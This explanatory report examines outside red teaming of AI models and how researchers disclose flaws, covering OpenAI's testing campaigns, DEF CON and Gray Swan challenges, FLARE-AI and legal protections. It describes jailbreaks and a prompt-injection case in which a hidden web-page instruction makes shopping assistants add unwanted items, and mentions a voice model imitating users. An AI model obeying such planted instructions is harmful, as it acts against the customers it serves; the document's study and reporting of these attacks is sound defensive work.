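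Expulsion removes a member who has proved unreliable and warns the rest. It does little harm to honest members if the organiser can show who leaked. An organiser that can't may be tempted to restrict everyone who resembles the suspect, as Microsoft did when it restricted companies by country. Microsoft's argument was reasonable, because a law that compels disclosure applies to honest companies too. But a Chinese vendor that had kept every secret since 2008 still got less notice than a competitor elsewhere.

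Harsh penalties also discourage people from owning up. Someone who sends a draft to the wrong address can limit the damage by saying so within the hour, but is less likely to do so if they are certain to be expelled. The linux-distros policy requires members who cause a leak to immediately tell the list and the person who reported the flaw, investigate the leak, and explain how they will prevent another. It doesn't make expulsion automatic. A community that receives early findings could copy this rule and expel only those who leak deliberately, hide a leak or keep making the same mistake.

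## How do corporate red teams and outsiders test together?

OpenAI has brought in outside testers for its major models since 2022, when it asked experts to look for risks in its image generator, DALL-E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company plans and runs these joint tests, which it calls campaigns. The paper is OpenAI's own account, so some testers may remember their campaigns differently.

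### Choosing the subjects and the testers

A campaign begins with a threat model, which describes who might use the system to cause harm, how, and to whom. OpenAI's staff usually choose the first subjects to test because they have seen early results and know what the developers expect the model to be good at and where earlier models caused trouble. They then write questions about each subject. In cybersecurity, for example, they might ask whether the model makes finding a flaw much faster or cheaper, or lets someone with less expertise do it.

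Outsiders know more than company staff about how useful an answer would be to someone who wanted to act on it. A chemist knows which steps of a procedure are difficult in practice, and can tell whether a model has removed a real obstacle or only repeated a textbook. Ahmad and colleagues say that outsiders help to narrow or broaden the list of subjects once they join. But staff choose the first subjects before they choose the testers, so the company may not invite anyone who would notice a risk its staff had missed.

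The right group of testers depends on the model. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized natural science, cybersecurity, and whether the model might act on its own or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned about misleading pictures and bias. It also considers testers' languages, locations, ages and education. The company can see the whole group and notice, for example, that nobody speaks Arabic, while a single tester may not know who else is taking part. But an experienced biologist probably knows better than OpenAI which other biologists to ask.

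Good testers become harder to find as models improve, because they have to spot mistakes in answers that would convince most people. The testers OpenAI chooses also get a head start on any research or business of their own that benefits from seeing a model early, a problem that Ahmad and colleagues call "picking early winners". If the company keeps inviting the same people, their advantage grows.

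### Choosing a version of the model

OpenAI then decides which version of the model the testers will use. Testers can use an early version to see what the model can do without safeguards, but that version may behave quite differently from the public product.

| Version | What testers can learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased, without safeguards | The model's underlying abilities and risks | How well safeguards work; some abilities, because the model is harder to use |
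| Unreleased, with some safeguards | Whether the model refuses when it should | Safeguards in the software around the model |
| Unreleased, with safeguards in the model and the software around it | Whether some of the surrounding safeguards work | Monitoring and enforcement that begin after release |
| Released product | How the whole system performs | The chance to report a flaw before the public has the model |

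The company knows, at least roughly, how the tested version will differ from the final one, but outsiders may not. Suppose a tester finds 20 ways to get harmful answers from an early version. Safeguards added later might block all of them or none, and the tester can't tell which without trying again on the finished system. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) says testers may use several versions during a campaign, which would let them check.

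### Instructions and records

Testers may reach the model through an ordinary product such as ChatGPT, which is closest to what users will experience. They may also use a connection that lets them send prompts from their own programs, which suits people who want to run hundreds of variations of a test. Others may use a special website that shows several answers side by side, which makes the answers easier to compare and comment on.

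OpenAI's instructions to testers may describe the model's known abilities, its safeguards and the subjects that matter most. The company often lets testers explore freely to discover new risks, but it may give them a threat model and a fixed format for their results when it wants to check a particular risk. It also decides how much to reveal about the safeguards. Testers who know how a safeguard works can concentrate on its weakest part, while those who don't know are in much the same position as the public, so a company could learn from both.

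Each tester records the prompt, the answer, the kind of harm, how serious it is, and the reason for that rating. The reason may be the most useful part of the record. For example, a nurse might rate an answer about a medicine as high-risk because the dose is safe for an adult but dangerous for a small child. An engineer who sees only the rating might think the nurse made a mistake.

### Turning findings into repeatable tests

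After a campaign, OpenAI's staff check whether the company's existing rules cover each finding. If not, they may write a new rule or change how they want the model to behave. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. This could help a fraudster, and it was also a fault in the product, which was supposed to use only a few preset voices. OpenAI added safeguards and built a test that detects when the model departs from those voices.

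Testers of DALL-E 3 found gaps in how the system handled misleading, sexual and self-harm images. OpenAI took some of their prompts and used GPT-4 to write many more like them. It also used GPT-4 to check whether DALL-E 3's language model, which rewrites a user's request before the system draws anything, had refused or sufficiently changed each forbidden request. Staff can repeat a test like this on every new version without paying for another campaign.

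A test made in this way mostly covers variations on problems people have already found. OpenAI also trains AI models to invent attacks, but says these models have tended to either repeat known attacks or produce new ones that don't work. Its researchers tried to solve this by rewarding the attacking model both for succeeding and for varying its attacks from earlier attempts. The better this works, the more time human testers can spend on risks that automated testing would miss.

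When a campaign ends, the company knows which findings it accepted, which it fixed and whether any affected the release. The testers may see only a few selected examples in the system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's tests and risks. Ahmad and colleagues accept that red teaming also needs thresholds set by people outside the company and some way to hold developers accountable for the risks testers discover. OpenAI's four steps include neither, so a tester who thinks a flaw should delay a release can argue for a delay but cannot impose one.

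### The first Generative Red Team

The Generative Red Team events at DEF CON gave outsiders a larger part in choosing the tasks. AI Village organised the first, in August 2023, with SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. According to the organisers' Business Wire press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people took part, including 220 community college students. Eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, supplied models.

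Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop to complete as many of 21 tasks as possible. One task was to get a model to make an arithmetic mistake, and another was to get it to describe an invented city or mountain range as real. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, also list a task in which the model had to claim a qualification it couldn't have, such as a therapist's licence. Getting a model to make a false claim about a historical political event earned 20 points, and getting it to show bias against a group of people earned 50, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in California. Independent judges reviewed the entries, and the three people with the most points each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500.

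Participants had 17,469 conversations with the models, or about eight each. ITPro Today reports 2,702 submissions, with success rates of 76%, 61% and 45% for different tasks. These rates are high for people who had less than an hour, but some of the tasks, such as getting a chatbot to do a sum wrong, were easy in 2023.

OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the summary of the findings that the organisers published that year. The most successful approaches were hard to tell from ordinary use, so a safeguard that blocked them would also block many honest users. The organisers also concluded that people could mislead a model by accident. For example, someone who mentions an opinion while asking a question may get an answer that agrees with them instead of a correct one. The models generally didn't make hostile conversations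 worse, and in a few cases calmed them down.

The event couldn't show whose model was safest, because the organisers' data didn't show which developer's model had produced each answer. The models also weren't comparable, since some developers had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied whole systems with extra safeguards. The report's five authors included people from Cohere and Google, two of the companies whose models were tested. They say they worked independently, but they gave the report to all their partners, including the companies, to review before publication.

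### Generative Red Team 2

For the second event, in August 2024, the organisers asked for much better evidence and used a single system, OLMo, an unusually open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Participants had to show that OLMo didn't live up to its model card, in which the organisers had deliberately made claims that no model could meet. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants submitted 200 reports in two days and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

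People from the Allen Institute and a partner, UL Research Institutes, judged the reports in the same room. They asked whether the problem was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the model card. They sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because a participant had shown only one example of a known kind of failure. The judges wanted evidence of a pattern, because a language model's answers vary and a single bad one may be chance.

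Many participants were used to ordinary bug bounties, where one working example is often enough, so the judges had to change the rules to keep them interested. The judges began paying $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants then found that they could produce single jailbreaks in bulk and collect $50 for each. At the end of the first day, the judges stopped paying for single jailbreaks and required participants to prove a more general failure.

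One security engineer was annoyed when the judges rejected his single examples, and again when they stopped paying for them. After several conversations with the judges, he won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work, bringing his total to $2,350. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. His case suggests that a public event can train testers as well as collect their findings, if the judges have time to explain their decisions.

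Another participant, with a background in policy research, noticed that the model card seemed to support using OLMo for legal advice. OLMo readily gave such advice, and some of it was wrong or invented. The Allen Institute had already ruled out this use in a document the participants didn't have. The judges added a warning to the model card during the event.

The judges also discovered a mistake by the organisers. OLMo worked alongside WildGuard, a separate model that checks for harmful requests and answers. WildGuard should have guaranteed a refusal whenever it detected a problem. Instead, the organisers had set it up to prompt OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, which OLMo sometimes failed to follow. Participants saw harmful answers getting through but couldn't see the settings that explained why. The judges had access to those settings, but noticed the problem only when they read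 the participants' reports.

The organisers planned everything in three months and had to combine four pieces of software that weren't made for the purpose. Participants couldn't mark individual answers as safe or unsafe, so they had to explain their judgements in a block of text. McGregor and colleagues consider the ability to mark answers the most valuable feature to add. They also admit that judging was easier because most participants were hackers with similar experience. A public programme that received reports about medicine, foreign law and religious customs would need judges who understood all of these.

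AI Village has since announced a third Generative Red Team, but does not appear to have published a comparable report on its results.

### A prize competition at Gray Swan Arena

Gray Swan's competitions run online, so people can keep trying for weeks. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the company held one with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Entrants attacked 22 models set up as agents, which can take actions such as looking up a customer's records or sending money. They didn't know which model they were attacking. They tried to get the models to carry out 44 kinds of harmful behaviour, which Gray Swan released as targets in four waves. Gray Swan (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts, about 62,000 successes and $171,800 in prizes.

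About 3.4% of attempts therefore succeeded. But an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 3.4% chance, someone who made 20 would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from failures and reuse what works. Success rates also differed widely between skilled and unskilled entrants.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Zou, Lin and colleagues, analyses the competition and describes a test built from some of the strongest attacks. Nearly all of the 19 models tested broke their rules on most of the 44 behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, and larger or more capable models weren't reliably safer. Developers have released many new models since then, so these rates may not describe current products.

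Gray Swan paid about $2.80 in prize money for each of its 62,000 successes. These examples are ideal for building a test that developers can run repeatedly, though they may come from a much smaller number of underlying flaws. The Generative Red Team paid an average of $37 for each report it received, including the many it rejected. It got far fewer findings, but participants had to argue that each one revealed a general problem, which made it easier for the developer to decide what to change.

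Keeping the models anonymous stopped entrants from concentrating on a famous company or avoiding one with a good reputation. It also kept them from using what they already knew about a particular model, knowledge that a criminal attacking a real product would usually have.

### What Microsoft's EXTRA has produced

Microsoft announced EXTRA on 27 July 2026, and its main result so far is funding for researchers. Two of its 18 university laboratories have disclosed how much they received. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports that the University of Washington received $25,000 for Tseng's laboratory, and NYU (2026) reports the same sum for its Alignment Research Group. If all 18 received the same amount, Microsoft gave $450,000 in total. Each $25,000 grant would pay for less than two months of the computing that Anthropic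 provides to each of its fellows.

The laboratories work on different subjects. Tseng studies how technology affects people's relationships and safety, and how designers can anticipate misuse. The group at NYU studies the longer-term risks of highly capable language models. Others study how people might attack AI systems or how defenders might use them. Nicolas Papernot, a professor at the University of Toronto, says in Microsoft's announcement that such partnerships give researchers access to frontier technology. In the announcement, Microsoft promises the laboratories money and closer collaboration but doesn't mention unreleased models.

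EXTRA's specialists are meant to join Microsoft's own tests, which would be closer to an OpenAI campaign. In July, Microsoft was still building this part of the network. It does not appear to have published any flaws the specialists found, tests they helped create, or papers the gifts paid for. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) presents the launch of EXTRA as part of the company's work on priority risks, though launching the network does not in itself make products safer.

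Expecting much research from a university within a few months of a gift would be unfair. The money comes without conditions, so a laboratory might also use it for something that never helps Microsoft directly. The specialists should be easier to judge, because after a year Microsoft could report how many tests they had joined, how many flaws they had found that its own team had missed, and how many of those flaws it had fixed.

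### Estimating what outsiders add

Suppose a company's own team finds 40 flaws in a model, and outsiders working separately find 30. If 12 flaws are on both lists, the two groups have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 flaws in total, and the company's team missed 18 of them.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of the total number of flaws. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, using a method called capture-recapture. For example, they might catch 40 fish, tag them and put them back in the lake. Later they catch 30 fish and find tags on 12, or 40%. If about 40% of all the fish in the lake are tagged, the lake contains about 100 fish.

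The estimated total number of flaws is N = n₁ × n₂ / m, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flaws each group found and m is the number both found. For the company, N is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. It knows of 58 flaws, so about 42 remain undiscovered.

Researchers have used this method on software for decades. Eick, Loader and colleagues applied it to software inspection in *Estimating Software Fault Content Before Coding* (1992). Reviewers read the same design document separately and listed the faults they found. The overlap between their lists helped the researchers estimate how many faults every reviewer had missed. A manager could then decide whether the document needed another review before coding began.

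With numbers this small, luck affects the estimate a lot. If the two lists had shared 9 flaws instead of 12, the estimate would have been 133. Even if all the method's assumptions hold, a standard calculation puts the total between about 65 and 130.

The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is usually false. Some flaws appear after a minute of ordinary conversation, and others only after weeks of expert work. Here is an example with 50 easy flaws and 200 hard ones, rounded to whole numbers.

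| Flaws | Total | Found by the company | Found by outsiders | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 28 | 20 | 11 |
| Hard | 200 | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| All | 250 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

One group has again found 40 flaws and the other 30, with 12 in common. The formula still gives a total of 100, but there are actually 250. Together the groups have found more than half of the easy flaws but only 6% of the hard ones, which may well be the ones a determined attacker spends weeks looking for. Their lists overlap a lot because both groups found many of the easy flaws, so the company wrongly concludes that it has found most of the flaws.

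In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2000), Briand, El Emam and colleagues compared several versions of the method. They found that estimates could be much too low when there were only a few inspectors, and recommended a version that accounts for some defects being harder to find than others. A company could follow this advice by keeping a separate list for each tester instead of combining the testers into two groups.

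The estimate can also be too high. If the company's team tests in English and the outsiders test in Tamil, they are looking in different places and may find only 3 of the same flaws, so the formula gives 400. A company that tells outsiders to concentrate on the same subjects as its own team will increase the overlap, which can make the estimate too low. The method works best when both groups test the same version for the same kinds of failure and don't see each other's results until they finish.

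Corporate red teams and outsiders also have to agree on what counts as one flaw. Two jailbreaks with different wording may exploit the same weakness. If the company counts them separately, it will miss a match between the two groups' lists and overestimate the total number of flaws. The judges at the second Generative Red Team faced a similar problem when they tried to separate systematic failures from single examples.

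A company could publish all three numbers without revealing anything about the flaws. Ahmad and colleagues give examples of what outsiders found for OpenAI, but don't compare these findings with a list from OpenAI's own team, so readers can't tell how many were new to the company. The numbers would be more useful with a severity rating for each flaw, because finding one way to empty a bank account matters more than finding 18 spelling mistakes.

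### Publicity or fixes?

Some critics doubt that public testing leads to many repairs. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, argue that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", which reassures people without protecting them. Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* criticizes companies for not showing what they do with the findings. It asks OpenAI for a more detailed report, since a public challenge could otherwise attract attention without outsiders knowing whether it improved a model.

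The first Generative Red Team is open to this criticism. About 2,500 people queued on the opening day, and the director of the White House's science office came to try the tasks. The organisers announced the number of messages within weeks, but planned to publish their main report the following February and the full data a year after the event. By then, developers could have replaced the models. The report's summary describes patterns in the conversations but lists no fixes.

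Organisers of the event reply that public testing finds things that companies would miss. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads Humane Intelligence, told ITPro Today that public testing includes more diverse perspectives than the typical professional red team. She told CyberScoop that the organisers were trying to understand how a complicated technology interacts with people. The organisers also suggested that developers use the conversations to evaluate later models, so the data could remain useful after a company retired the original ones.

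This is a good argument for holding such events, but it doesn't address the complaint about repairs. The second event does so better, because the developer's representatives attended and changed the model card as reports came in. Participants also found jailbreaks that the Allen Institute hadn't known about, and McGregor and colleagues expected the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* calls the event's attention to rigour a step in the right direction, but asks how companies make sure that their own red teaming prevents harm.

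A change to a document is still a weak fix. McGregor and colleagues say the warning about legal advice makes responsible users much less likely to repeat two earlier incidents in which lawyers gave courts cases that chatbots had invented. But a lawyer who doesn't check whether a case exists may not read a model card either. Training the model to refuse, or to warn the user in its answer, would reach more people.

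Outsiders can at least find out what happened after the second event, because the organisers published the starting version of the model card and a record of every change they made to it. Because OLMo is open, researchers can also repeat the reported attacks on later versions without asking for permission. Outsiders who test an unreleased model under a non-disclosure agreement usually have to rely on the developer to tell them whether it fixed what they found.

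## What may an outside researcher report and publish, and what protects them?

People who test a released product on their own usually haven't signed a non-disclosure agreement, so they don't need the developer's approval to publish. But they accepted the product's terms of use when they opened an account, and those terms may forbid the test itself. They also have to decide whom to tell about a flaw, which is harder when several companies' products share it.

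### One flaw in three products

Dana, an invented researcher, studies AI shopping assistants. She hides an instruction on her own web page for any AI reading it to add a birthday card to the customer's basket. She then asks an assistant made by a company called Alder to buy a kettle from the page. In 14 of 20 attempts, it also adds the card. The same instruction works in 11 of 20 attempts on an assistant made by Birch and 3 of 20 on one made by Cedar.

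Dana writes to all three companies on the same day. Alder has a form for such reports and asks her to keep quiet until it has a fix. Birch has two forms. Its security team decides that the content team should handle the model's behaviour, and the report takes 30 days to reach someone who can act on it. Cedar has only an email address. An employee there tries the line five times, sees nothing wrong and closes the report. If the line works 15% of the time, there is a 44% chance that all five attempts fail, so the employee may have been unlucky.

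Alder installs a filter on day 20 and tells Dana she can publish. Birch wants her to wait until day 120, which is 90 days after its staff understood the problem. Unknown to Dana, a travel agency has built its own assistant on Birch's model, and the agency doesn't know about the flaw. Cedar has also released an older model for anyone to download, and it can't change the copies on other people's computers.

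If Dana publishes everything on day 20, she exposes Birch's customers for 100 days, but if she says nothing until day 120, Cedar's customers go without a warning that could help them. So she publishes in two parts. On day 20, she writes that hidden text can make shopping assistants add unwanted goods and advises people to check their baskets, without naming a company or giving the wording of the hidden text. On day 120, she publishes the rest, although Cedar still hasn't fixed anything.

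### Where coordinated disclosure fails

Coordinated disclosure in its simplest form suits a flaw that one vendor can fix with one patch. Software security also has ways to handle flaws that affect several products. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, for example, helps researchers and vendors agree on how to handle a report. On the linux-distros list, a fix for one member usually works for the others because they share the faulty code. But Alder's filter may not work for Birch, which runs a different model in different software. Each of the three companies may need its own fix, and the fixes will take different amounts of time.

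It's also hard to tell whether a company has fixed an AI flaw. After Alder installs its filter, Dana tries the line another 20 times and never gets a birthday card. This is encouraging, but a line that still worked 13% of the time would fail 20 times in a row about 6% of the time. The filter may have made the attack less likely to work without stopping it.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a machine learning model has no clear boundary between an exploited and an unexploited state. Users of an online service often can't see which version of a model they have. If Dana tests a model on Monday and the company changes it on Tuesday, its staff may conclude in good faith that she was wrong.

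Many flaws carry over from one developer's model to another's. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel say that many researchers report such flaws to only one of the affected developers or to none. They don't give a count, but the claim is plausible because reporting to every affected developer means filling in several forms for no extra reward. A developer that receives a report has little reason to help a competitor by passing it on, and the FLARE-AI team found little evidence that developers do.

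### Three proposals for reporting AI flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard reports and rules for testers, broader disclosure programmes, and a shared system for sending reports to everyone affected. The paper has 34 authors from software security, machine learning, law, social science and policy.

A standard report would identify the system and the time of the test, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy it violates. For a flaw in a model's answers, Longpre and Appel also want researchers to state how often the bad answer appears. This would have helped Cedar, because an employee who knew that the line had worked in 3 of 20 attempts would have realised that five attempts weren't enough. At that 15% rate, it takes 19 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the bad answer at least once.

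The rules of engagement would set out what researchers may do during a test. Software companies already have such rules, which typically require testers to stay within the systems the company has opened to testing, leave other people's data alone and report flaws promptly. The rules protect the company's customers and let a researcher show later that a test was legitimate.

The second proposal is for companies to accept reports about safety and trustworthiness as well as security. Longpre and Appel want reporters to be able to discuss problems with the company anonymously, which is difficult with the single email address that many companies offer. They also want companies to promise not to take legal action against researchers without evidence that they broke the rules.

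Broader programmes would bring in more bad reports. The maintainers of log4j already have trouble with AI-generated submissions, and a company that also accepted complaints about bias or bad medical advice would have to read far more submissions and would need staff who could judge them. Requiring success rates should help a little, because running a test 20 times takes some work, though a dishonest person can invent the numbers.

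Longpre and Appel recommend HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Humane Intelligence as platforms for these programmes. People from all three helped write the paper, and the platforms could gain customers if developers followed its advice. A developer could also build its own system, so the argument for accepting more kinds of report doesn't depend on who runs the platform.

The third proposal would change the most for Dana. She would send one report to a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass it to Alder, Birch, Cedar and the travel agency. The centre would decide how long to keep a sensitive flaw secret, consider requests for more time and eventually publish the report. Dana would no longer have to weigh the interests of Birch's customers against those of Cedar's by herself.

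However, the centre would need to know who uses which model, and companies often don't reveal this. It would also be an attractive target, because it would hold details of unfixed flaws in many companies' products. It would have no obvious power over Cedar, but it could still publish on the agreed date, which would give a slow company a reason to hurry.

Forwarding a report can also expose the researcher who wrote it to legal action. Alder may have promised not to sue Dana, but Birch has not. Under its bug bounty rules, GitHub, which hosts software projects, notifies the researcher and gets an affected third party to commit to no legal action before giving it the substance of a report. GitHub shares the researcher's name only with written permission. A coordination centre could adopt the same rule, but a company that refused to make the promise would not receive the warning.

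### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues presented in June 2026, is an attempt to build part of this system. It consists of an open-source form and software that sends the completed report to several recipients. Before designing it, the team compared 12 existing channels for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security organisations and public databases.

Only 3 of the 12 let reporters stay anonymous. Nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations. The forms range from 7 to 53 fields.

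| Reporting system | Which AI systems does it cover? | Anonymous reports? | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security form on Bugcrowd | OpenAI's | No | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic's form on HackerOne | Anthropic's | Yes | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google's AI vulnerability form | Google's | No | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| CERT Coordination Center | Any | Yes | 13 | 23–29 |
| MITRE ATLAS, a record of attacks on AI | Any | No | 15 | 53 |
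| AI Incident Database | Any | Yes | 7 | 19 |
| FLARE-AI | Any | Yes | 6 | 17–30 |

The team examined most of these forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so some may have changed. People are more likely to finish a short form, but developers told the team that they need to know the exact model and version, whether the person used a website or another company's product, and the person's location. Most forms collect only the model's name or leave reporters to add the rest in their own words. Only CERT's and Google's forms have a question about whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, although the organisations that receive reports consider this critical in deciding what to handle first.

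FLARE-AI's form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the third is yes, the form stops and directs the person to the appropriate authorities, because possessing or sending such material can be a crime even for someone reporting it. According to the team, only one of the 12 existing systems, the AI Incident Database, gives guidance on this.

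The first two answers determine which questions come next. Dana would answer no to the first, since she has only tested her own page, and yes to the second. She would select all three assistants, and the form would suggest relevant company policies and places to send the report. She could then download the report and handle everything herself, or have FLARE-AI send it to the recipients she chose. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, so a thief could steal less from it than from a central archive.

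The software produces reports in a format that other computer systems can read and sort. Several organisations that advised the team have agreed to connect to it. Some recipients on its list run public databases, so Dana should probably leave them out until she is ready to publish. FLARE-AI can't make Cedar read her report, and it can't get the three companies to agree on a date. She would still need a coordinator such as CERT for that.

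There is little evidence so far that FLARE-AI works. Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including nine from AI developers and one from AI Village. Security researchers in the group used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. They found some terms confusing and some questions without an "unknown" option, so the team changed the form.

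These sessions probably made FLARE-AI easier to use, but Longpre and colleagues don't report how long people took or how the results compared with existing forms. They leave to future research whether it increases the number of reports or helps companies deal with them faster. One simple test would be to give 40 researchers the same flaw, have half report it through FLARE-AI and half through the companies' own forms, and count how many reports from each group let the companies' staff reproduce the flaw.

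### What companies accept

A report sent to the right company can still be out of scope. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, covers attacks that hijack an AI agent, but only if they work at least half the time. It excludes general jailbreaks and handles some types of harm through private campaigns.

If Alder, Birch and Cedar all used OpenAI's threshold, Dana's results would qualify at Alder and narrowly at Birch, but not at Cedar. If the line's true success rate at Birch is 55%, it would still work fewer than 10 times out of 20 in about a quarter of repeat tests. A fair programme would therefore need to specify how many attempts it requires and whether the company's own attempts count.

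The threshold makes reports easier to check and keeps out flukes, which the judges at the second Generative Red Team also wanted to avoid. But a rare failure can affect many people. If 10,000 Cedar customers visited a page with Dana's line on it, about 1,500 would get an unwanted birthday card. For an attack that emptied a bank account, even a 1% success rate would be far too high. A company could set a lower threshold for attacks that do more harm.

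OpenAI also has good reason to limit reports of jailbreaks, since the participants at that event learned to produce them in bulk. But people who find a jailbreak still want to tell somebody. The FLARE-AI team says many jailbreaks end up on social media, sometimes irresponsibly, partly because it is hard to find the right place to report them. A company that doesn't want to pay for jailbreaks could still accept unpaid reports.

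Google defines four categories of prompt attack, three of which qualify for its vulnerability programme, and directs complaints about content elsewhere. Anthropic takes security reports through HackerOne and has a separate bounty for model safety, which the FLARE-AI team describes as invitation-only. In these programmes, the same bad answer may count as a security flaw if an attacker caused it and as a content problem if it arose without an attack, and Dana can't always tell which happened.

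Anthropic's disclosure policy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, limits researchers to what is "minimally required" to prove that a flaw exists. This limit makes sense for a database of customer records, where a single look is enough. It is harder to apply to a model that fails 15% of the time, because a convincing report needs many attempts. A policy written for AI could allow repeated tests on the researcher's own account and keep the stricter rule for anything that touches other people's data.

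### The dispute over data

BT6's leaders declined to join a closed challenge run by Anthropic and asked the company to release the results. In the February 2025 challenge, people tried to get past Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen users' messages to Claude and its replies. Anthropic reports that 339 people took part, that they held more than 300,000 conversations, and that four of them got through all eight levels. The company described the successful methods in general terms but does not appear to have released the conversations.

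Open data would let outsiders check the company's conclusions. Readers of Anthropic's account know that four people succeeded, but they can't see how close the others came or whether the judging was fair. A university laboratory could also use the conversations to test a new safeguard without recruiting hundreds of testers, and the testers could learn from one another. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) describe researchers so unsure what they may publish that they show their findings only to a few friends. Other people then find it harder to repeat the work, and the public hears about problems later.

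However, a jailbreak that works on Claude may also work on a model whose developer doesn't know about the jailbreak. Zou and colleagues found many attacks that worked on more than one model in their analysis of Gray Swan's competition. The models' answers may also contain the dangerous instructions that participants were trying to get, and participants may have typed things they wouldn't want strangers to read.

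These objections apply more strongly to some of a challenge's results than to others. Anthropic could publish its judging rules and the number of people who reached each level without helping an attacker. Conversations in which the attack failed are riskier, because an attacker could learn from a near miss, but Anthropic could probably publish most of them after a delay and a check for private information. Successful attacks are the most useful to defenders and the most dangerous. Anthropic could share them first with other developers and a few outside researchers, then publish them once the methods no longer worked.

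BT6's request therefore seems right about the scoring but too broad if it includes every successful conversation straight away. BT6 was still reasonable to press for better terms by refusing to take part, since a company that wants skilled testers has to offer something they value. But Anthropic could find other testers, and BT6 gave up the chance to show it could get past the safeguard.

In its disclosure policy, Anthropic recognises researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they discover and asks only to coordinate the timing. But it also tells them not to reveal a flaw to anyone else without notice. CyberScoop quotes both parts but doesn't report how Anthropic handles a disagreement over the date. The policy covers what researchers find themselves. It doesn't help someone who wants to study the thousands of conversations other participants had with Claude, because Anthropic holds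 those.

### Contract terms and account bans

A company can stop a researcher by closing their account, without going to court. In early 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues examined the policies of seven AI developers and found that most prohibited the kinds of test used to find unsafe behaviour. The team knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image generator Midjourney while doing public-interest research. Midjourney had suspended the most. It repeatedly banned, without warning or explanation, an artist who was investigating whether its system copied existing pictures. He spent hundreds of dollars on new accounts, and Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

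The team found evidence of an appeals process at only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. These policies are now more than two years old. The evidence about their effects on researchers comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, most of whom had gone ahead with their research. These discussions would miss anyone who decided against doing research because of the terms, so the team may have underestimated how many people such rules discourage.

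An account ban can hurt researchers more than the threat of a lawsuit because they may need the same account for other work. Some therefore choose safer subjects or wait to see what happens to someone else first. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre add in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but, as of 2024, had not done the same for AI safety research.

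Many researchers avoided bans by testing Meta's Llama, which they could download. But finding a flaw in a downloaded model doesn't prove that ChatGPT has it too, since ChatGPT has many more users and extra safeguards around the model.

### The law on computer misuse

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they were given. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and companies can sue. Lawyers disagree about how it applies to someone who uses an ordinary account to make a model misbehave.

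When the New York Times sued OpenAI for using its articles, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's own research on the model amounted to hacking, according to Longpre and colleagues. OpenAI was defending itself, not suing an independent researcher, but someone without the newspaper's lawyers might take the allegation as a warning.

In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, while trying to avoid harm and using the results mainly to make people safer. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money from the owner to keep it quiet doesn't qualify. Under the policy, breaking a website's terms of service is not enough by itself for a federal charge.

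Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Dana's birthday card fairly clearly involves a security flaw, because an outsider is controlling someone else's assistant. A researcher who studies whether a model gives worse career advice to women isn't investigating a security flaw in the usual sense. If that researcher had only broken the terms of service, they could still rely on the rule about those terms, which isn't limited to security.

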